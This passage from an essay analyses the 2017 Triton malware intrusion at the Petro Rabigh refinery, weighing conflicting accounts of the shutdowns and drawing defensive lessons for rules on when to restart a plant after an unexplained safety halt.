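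The intruders had two more months inside the network and ran their programs several times. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers began a safety shutdown, and the refinery was offline for ten days. When the US Department of Justice announced charges against a Russian government employee, it likewise alleged that the malware caused a fault that triggered two automatic emergency shutdowns.

Other accounts date the shutdowns differently. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) puts the second on 7 August. It and E&E News both put the first on a Saturday, although 2 June 2017 was a Friday. These differences don't affect the order of events.

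The financial loss is harder to determine. Idaho National Laboratory describes a complete shutdown and puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. But E&E News says the company sells more than $9 billion of products a year, or about $25 million a day. Either the shutdown affected only part of the complex, as E&E News reports, or the estimate leaves out most of the lost sales.

#### A clean inspection that should have raised suspicion

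The accounts also disagree about what the June inquiry found, and this disagreement matters more for a restart rule. Julian Gutmanis, who helped with the response in August, told a conference that the controllers' maker, Schneider Electric, had collected logs, checked the machine's mechanics and dealt with what it thought was a mechanical problem. He called the investigation "insufficient".

In its reply, printed by Dark Reading, Schneider said that its staff had not been on site and that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Cutting the power had erased their memory, so the laboratory could not tell whether an intruder had been in them. It tested whether the parts worked, found no fault and sent them back. E&E News reports that tests on site, as well as those in the laboratory, found nothing very unusual.

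If Schneider is right, nobody had explained the shutdown when the plant restarted. A clean inspection should even have raised suspicion. Suppose there was a 5% chance that an intruder had caused the shutdown and a 95% chance of a hardware fault. Suppose also that the laboratory finds 70% of hardware faults, and that after an intrusion it would find nothing wrong with the parts. Finding no fault then raises the probability of an intrusion from 5% to about 15%. (These figures are invented, and the real prior was probably lower, since nobody had publicly reported an attack on a safety system before.)

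A restart rule should therefore require an explanation of the halt, and "no fault found" isn't one. The inquiry must also be able to detect manipulation. Inspecting parts whose memory is blank can rule out hardware faults, but it can't otherwise help show whether there was an intruder. So staff should copy a controller's memory before cutting its power, and somebody should examine the systems connected to it.

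That wider search would probably have succeeded at Petro Rabigh. According to Gutmanis, the company's antivirus software had flagged traffic from Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, and there were remote connections from the office network to the engineering workstations. Idaho National Laboratory lists 14 signs that staff had a better than usual chance of noticing in the 90 days before the August shutdown.

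#### How long to stay stopped

The decision to restart is a new choice between complying and halting, and the convoy's thresholds apply unchanged. The time already lost should not affect that choice. A quiet period after the halt isn't very reassuring, because the enemy may have nothing to manipulate while the plan is stopped.

At a 15% probability of intrusion, keeping the refinery shut for another week of searching, with an 80% chance of finding the intruders, would have been justified if an undetected attack was likely to do more than about eight times the harm of the week's outage. An attack at Petro Rabigh might have released toxic hydrogen sulphide or caused an explosion, so the harm would probably have been that large. Restarting in June may still have been reasonable, but the company had little reason to stop looking for the cause, because it could have searched the network while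 the refinery ran.

If nobody can find the cause, the plan can restart with precautions, which is a form of partial halt. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only controllers that staff had left in "program" mode, which permits changes to their code. Taking every controller out of that mode before restarting would have added almost nothing to the loss.

A rule that required a complete explanation before a restart would be too strict. Full understanding of Triton came only in November, so the rule would have kept the refinery closed for about three months. The company restarted in mid-August, when it knew the cause in outline and specialists were still removing the malware. In WaterISAC's *Inside Triton, the World's "Most Murderous" Malware* (2019), Gutmanis recalls that working in the running plant was nerve-racking.

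During the clean-up, the company changed passwords and began sending login codes by text message, but the intruders altered the telephone numbers in its contact lists so that the codes came to them. They might also have been able to forge a message that the plant was safe to restart. The approval to restart, like the order to halt, should therefore be sent through a channel that the intruders haven't reached.
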